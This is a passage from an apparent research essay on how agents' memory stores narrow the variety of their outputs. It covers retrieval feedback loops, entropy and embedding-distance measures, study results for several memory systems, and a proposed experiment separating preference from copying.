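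Training seems essential. When the same model wrote reflections without this training, it solved 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 12.9% when it wrote none. The memory writers that Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues studied had no such training for their benchmarks. Rewarding a model only when its reflection helps the next attempt encourages reflections that keep the important details, whereas an ordinary memory writer gets no feedback on whether its lessons worked.

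Writing useful reflections was also easier in LaMer because each one concerned an earlier attempt at the same task from the same starting position, so it never had to apply to a task with different surface details. The model did not revise a growing store of lessons over hundreds of steps either. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write helpful notes about the puzzle it is solving, but not that it can form a strategy that works on different puzzles.

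In a separate experiment, the LaMer agent trained on four types of household task in ALFWorld, then solved 81.0% of tasks of one new type and 50.2% of another, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This improvement came from weight changes during training, not from episodes in a memory store. At least part of what transferred was a better way of exploring and learning from mistakes. On the weights-only view, this would count as learning, though the reflections would still be memos.

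Other cases in which lessons did better, such as the full WorldMind system's lead over raw records, differ in several ways at once from the cases in which they did worse. The lessons had different writers, were revised a different number of times, and were tested at different distances from the original episodes. Testing each memory format on all four kinds of task would help to separate these factors. The experimenter would use the same histories to prepare raw trajectories, lessons from a single pass, lessons updated after every episode, and guidance written separately for each test task, all with the same number of tokens in the prompt.

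If trajectories help mainly because the model copies them, their advantage should be largest on tasks with the same structure and surface and become a disadvantage on surface-only tasks. Lessons that capture the structure should do better on structure-only tasks. If repeated updating removes the conditions from lessons, the streamed versions should do worse than the single-pass versions on surface-only tasks, where an agent needs to know when a lesson does not apply.

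## Measuring whether retrieved memories narrow the output

Copying from memory eventually causes errors on tasks with one right answer, but when many answers are acceptable, every copy may be good, and the only symptom is that the agent's answers grow more alike. For example, an agent that keeps writing stories about the sea makes no mistakes, and it looks much like a writer with a favourite subject.

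### How the loop works

Suppose the agent happens to set its first two stories at sea, and the memory writer saves both. When someone asks for a third story, the retriever returns the first two because they closely match the request. The model reads them and writes another sea story, which the program also saves. Each round makes the next sea story more likely, whether or not readers enjoyed the earlier ones. A retriever that favours recently retrieved entries strengthens this loop. A memory writer that rereads its old notes may also strengthen it, since Zhang and colleagues suspect that early lessons anchor later rewrites.

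How far the output narrows depends on how the model responds to a mixed set of entries. An agent that copies one random entry, as in the Pólya urn, can settle at any share of sea stories. An agent that retrieves three random entries and follows the majority behaves differently. If a share s of the stored stories are about the sea, the next one will be too with probability

3s² − 2s³.

The probability is 0.65 when s is 0.6 and 0.90 when s is 0.8. It is above s when s is over a half and below s when s is under a half, so the store drifts towards having only sea stories or none. The first few stories largely determine which, because one entry shifts the balance of a small store much more than that of a large one.

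*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with facts. Models answered questions from a store of records that began 90% false, and the program added each answer to the store and never deleted anything. The false share ended above 51% in 173 of 220 runs, below 31% in 39, and between those levels in eight. Models were more likely to copy a falsehood when more of the retrieved records contained it, and the first few steps usually fixed the direction. These results support the mechanism but don't show how fast an agent's style would narrow. Most of the experiments also retrieved records at random, and ranking them by similarity changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

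No outcome ever favoured the sea, but an observer who meets the story-writing agent after fifty stories could easily take its repeated sea theme for taste. The theme survives a cleared prompt, and a memory transplant would probably pass it on. Another agent with the same model may write only about deserts. The story-writing agent may even report that it loves the sea, since that is a natural inference from its own stories.

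*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that models' stories resemble one another more than human stories do, even without a memory store. This measurement therefore also needs the empty-store baseline, to separate the effect of memory from similarity that would occur without it.

### Counting groups and computing entropy

To measure variety, the experimenter freezes the memory store, asks one open question ten times in separate prompts, such as "Suggest a setting for a short story", and then groups the answers that do the same job. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts two answers in the same group unless a person who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two descriptions of a fishing boat would count as one setting.

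The number of groups is the simplest measure, but it ignores how evenly the answers fall among them. Entropy takes this into account:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The result, in bits, is 0 when all ten answers fall into one group and 3.32 when all ten differ.

Suppose seven answers are set at sea, two in a desert and one in a city. The three terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, so the entropy H is 1.16 bits. If the answers instead form five groups of two, each term is 0.464 and H is 2.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equal-sized groups that would have the same entropy, which is 2.2 in the first case and 5 in the second. Groups of four, three and three have an entropy of 1.57 bits, well above the 1.16 bits of the first case, which also has three groups.

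Ten answers can form at most ten groups, and both measures tend to rise as the sample grows, so every condition needs the same number of answers. An LLM usually groups the answers, and people should check its groupings. Tan and colleagues had two people group 100 sets of answers and compared the groupings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two people's groupings scored 0.84 against each other, and the LLM's scored 0.76 and 0.79 against theirs.

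### Measuring wording separately from content

Grouping answers by the job they do deliberately ignores style, so wording needs its own measure. An agent could suggest ten different settings in the same style and get the highest possible score, or recommend the same fishing boat in ten different styles and score zero.

*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) measures variety of content as the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of stories. For vocabulary, it uses one minus the share of words two stories have in common. If two stories use 300 different words between them and share 120, the distance is 1 − 120/300 = 0.6. This distance reflects subject as well as style, because a desert story needs different nouns from a sea story. The paper therefore makes the same comparison with pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun, which reflect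 sentence structure more than subject.

Measuring only how much texts vary in content can miss large differences in how much they vary in style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 by LLMs on the same topics. The average distance in content was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. On a separate measure of style, the average distance was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models.

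Similar entries in a memory store don't necessarily mean that the agent's output has narrowed. A purchasing agent's entries, for example, will resemble one another simply because its orders do. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) examined 805 snapshots of memory stores to find out whether rising similarity gives early warning of falling accuracy. In the seven series where both changes could be dated, the median lead of average similarity over accuracy was zero. Seven series is a small sample, and the study measured accuracy rather than variety, but it gives no reason to measure similarity in the store instead of sampling the agent's answers.

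### What memory systems did to variety

Tan and colleagues built 1,000 cases from real conversations between people and chatbots. In each case, a user had revealed a preference, and the test question was about the same category in a different situation. For example, if a user preferred Python for one kind of cloud program, the question might be which programming language to teach in an introductory school class. They mixed the conversation that revealed the preference with unrelated ones to create histories averaging about 38 sessions. Six models answered each question ten times under each condition. The table shows the average change in entropy compared with no memory.

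| Added to the prompt | Change in entropy |
|---|---|
| Full history | +2.4% |
| Entries from MemoryOS | −21.8% |
| Retrieved sessions, unedited | −22.8% |
| Entries from MemoryBank | −39.6% |
| Entries from A-Mem | −39.9% |
| Entries from Mem0 | −46.7% |

The average drop across the five memory systems was 34.1%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, all ten answers fell into one group in about 34% of cases with memory, versus 6% without.

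In one case, a user had praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny, and the question was which musician should represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each. With four of the five memory systems, it named Metheny all ten times. In several of those answers, Metheny, an American, represented France, probably because the user had written in French. The model evidently used the stored name even when it was a poor answer.

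Tan and colleagues kept only questions that had drawn varied answers without memory. Because this makes the baseline entropy high, almost any change to the prompt could look like narrowing. The full history is a useful check, since it changed the prompt far more than any memory system did and left average entropy almost unchanged. But the effect differed between models, with entropy falling by about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rising by about a fifth for GLM-5.3-Flash.

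Since the full history contains the same preference, most of the narrowing must come from how memory systems process that history. Extraction may contribute by turning a long conversation into a plain statement such as "the user considers Pat Metheny a genius". Retrieval may contribute by selecting the relevant session and leaving out most of the rest. A further experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna helps separate these effects. The table shows the change in the average number of groups relative to the average of 3.56 without memory.

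| Entries retrieved | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited sessions | −1.27 | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| MemoryBank | −1.15 | −1.13 | −1.00 |
| A-Mem | −1.29 | −1.33 | −1.07 |
| Mem0 | −1.13 | −1.24 | −1.16 |

When the retriever returned only one entry, unedited sessions narrowed the output about as much as extracted notes did, so selection is enough to narrow it. Extraction seems to matter when the retriever returns several entries, perhaps because the other material in whole conversations dilutes the preference more than a few extra notes do.

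But dilution can't fully explain this. Twenty unedited sessions, about half the typical history, still reduced the output by 0.88 groups, while the full history reduced it by only 0.06 for this model. The retriever may have placed the relevant session more prominently, or the model may treat text differently when the prompt presents it as memory. Moving the relevant session to the top of the full history would test the first possibility.

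None of the remedies that Tan and colleagues tried closed the gap:

- Asking for a novel answer in the system prompt had little effect.
- Rewording the question ten ways raised entropy in every condition but left all five memory systems below the baselines.
- Raising the temperature above 1.0 gave only small gains.
- More reasoning slightly reduced variety.
- Longer histories and more retrieved entries generally helped, but not enough.

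Because the histories were fixed, these results show how much one pass through a memory system narrows the output, but not whether the narrowing grows as the agent stores and retrieves its own answers.

### Scoring how far an answer depends on memory

Measuring entropy requires many answers to the same question. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores single answers for memory anchoring, or how heavily an answer relies on memory. An LLM judge reads the request, the retrieved memory and the answer, then gives a score from 1 to 5. At 1, the answer draws on general knowledge and uses memory only as a loose hint about the topic. At 3, memory shapes what the answer includes, but the model does much of its own reasoning. At 5, the answer continues the stored work so closely that it makes little sense without that work. The judge considers content, reasoning and style,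 with slightly less weight on style.

To check the judge's scores, ten volunteers compared 1,000 pairs of answers that it had scored differently and said which answer in each pair relied more on memory. On a subset of 100 pairs with three human labels each, the judge agreed with people 83% of the time. Agreement among the people was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These results support the judge's ranking of answers, but they don't establish that people would also consider a score of 4 high, because nobody rated answers on the scale itself.

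Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 invented histories of research and tutoring projects. They asked for low, medium or high reliance on memory, or gave no instruction. Scores clustered at 4 and 5 in every case, and changing the instruction from low to high made little difference. In one request, they asked for new ideas for a training method and told the model to ignore the historical framework. The answer kept the old method's difficulty measure, its ten groups of documents and its schedule for introducing them.

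Some of this dependence may be unavoidable, because an agent can hardly revise a project's method without relying closely on the project. Consistent with this, the mismatch between requested and actual reliance was largest for revisions and smallest for explanations of concepts.

Training brought the models' dependence on memory closer to the requested level. Since models rarely produced answers with low dependence, Huang and colleagues made training examples from existing answers by rewriting each request to ask for the level its answer already showed. They fine-tuned the two Qwen models on 7,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were good and matched the requested level. The average gap between the requested and actual scores fell from 1.59 to 1.19 for the smaller model and from 1.57 to 1.13 for the larger one, while measured quality stayed about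 the same.

Those averages are weaker evidence of control than they seem. If all five levels were requested equally often, an agent that ignored the request and always scored 3 would have an average gap of 1.2. A human test on the larger model gives better evidence. People shown two answers written for different target levels correctly identified the one meant to be more dependent 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the untrained model with detailed instructions.

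### When narrowing is what a preference should do

The main difficulty with all these measures is that a real preference also reduces variety. If readers have rated sea stories far above the rest, an agent that has learned from those ratings should write more sea stories. The entropy of its output might fall from 2.32 bits to 1.16, just as it would if the agent were copying.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by counting only useful options. For each user and question, an LLM listed the suggestions that would help that user, and the researchers measured what share of them the answer included. Omitting an unsuitable option did not lower the score. Averaged over thirteen models, answers included 81% of useful options with no personal information, 55% with retrieved memory, 43% with a user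 profile and 40% with both. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to have been unwarranted, though its size is uncertain. A regression in the same paper, based on a smaller sample, estimates the effects at only 5.5 points for the profile and 2.5 for memory, if it uses the same scale.

The equivalent test for an agent's own preference is to record equally good outcomes for two options. If sea and desert stories earned the same ratings, an agent whose preference rests on ratings has no reason to stop writing desert stories. Three further tests can help when the outcomes favour one option.

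**Unrelated questions.** A preference for sea stories shouldn't affect how the agent names a spreadsheet or suggests a lunch, so the experimenter compares the fall in entropy on related and unrelated questions. If entropy falls by 1.2 bits on story settings and only 0.1 bits on lunches, the narrowing is selective. If the fall on lunches is instead 1.0 bits, the retrieved memories are narrowing the model's output in general.

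A retriever can make this test too easy by returning nothing for unrelated questions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, retrieved memory alone caused few irrelevant personal references, but a separate step first decided whether to retrieve anything. The experimenter should run the test once with normal retrieval and once with the sea stories added by hand. If the agent passes only the first version, its selectivity comes from the retriever. Spillover does occur. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory lowered scores by 26 to 61% on a benchmark of irrelevant references, excessive agreement and repetition, though the combined score cannot show how much variety was lost.

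**Neutral rewording.** The experimenter rewrites the stored stories as plain records that keep their ratings, as with the purchasing agent's entries, and measures content and wording again. If the agent's preference rests on the ratings, it should still choose from a narrow range of settings, but its wording should become varied again.

Someone may ask for a desert story, or give a reason to avoid the sea, such as that the readers have just finished six books about it. An agent with a preference for sea stories can set that preference aside, whereas an agent anchored to its retrieved memories may fill the desert with tides and harbours. Huang and colleagues found that a direct request can have only a weak effect.

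The request must first work on the same model with an empty store. Otherwise, its failure may reflect poor instruction-following rather than memory. Apparent success also needs checking, because memory can still influence a model's output after the model stops mentioning it. Wang and colleagues asked models to consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 16 to 91 out of 100, but its share of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%, far below the 83% it reached without personal information.

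### What a test of an agent's own style would need

MemBubble and the anchoring study both concern memories of users. The preference in MemBubble belonged to the person asking, and the stored work in the anchoring study came from a shared project. Neither followed an agent that repeatedly read and extended its own work.

The closest field evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,076 agents there and measured the average distance in meaning between an agent's posts in the same week. This distance averaged 0.49 for agents followed for eight weeks, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users. It fell by 0.013 a week over agents' first four weeks, while Reddit users showed no decline. One owner said his agent had begun using "the same wording" and giving identical replies to different posts.

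The loop would produce this result, but the study did not isolate memory. Owners chose the instructions and source material, and the agents read one another's posts. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that models' outputs converge through conversation alone. Lai and colleagues also found that agents became slightly more similar to their peers, which would not be expected from a loop running separately in each agent.

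Measuring variety both within and between agents can help to separate these causes. If every agent gives the same number of answers, then

pooled entropy = average entropy within agents + entropy due to differences between agents.

Suppose five agents always choose the sea and five always choose the desert. Each agent's answers have an entropy of 0, but the pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit. If all ten always choose the sea, both entropies are 0. The first pattern should appear when retrieved memories lead each agent to repeat its own accidental early choices, and the second when the agents share a strong built-in tendency or converge through conversation.

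In a direct test, an experimenter would start many copies of one agent with empty memory stores, keep them apart and give them the same series of open-ended story-writing tasks. Some copies would save and retrieve their own work, and others would work without memory. Half of the copies with memory would receive the same rating for every story, and the other half would receive higher ratings for stories with one particular setting. At intervals, the experimenter would duplicate each agent, freeze the duplicate's memory store and sample ten answers to related and unrelated questions, measuring content and wording separately.

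Any extra narrowing among agents with identical ratings must come from the loop, since their outcomes don't favour any setting. If the other agents narrow further towards the rewarded setting, outcomes are also contributing. Reversing the ratings halfway through would then show whether the agents can leave a setting that dominates their memory stores.
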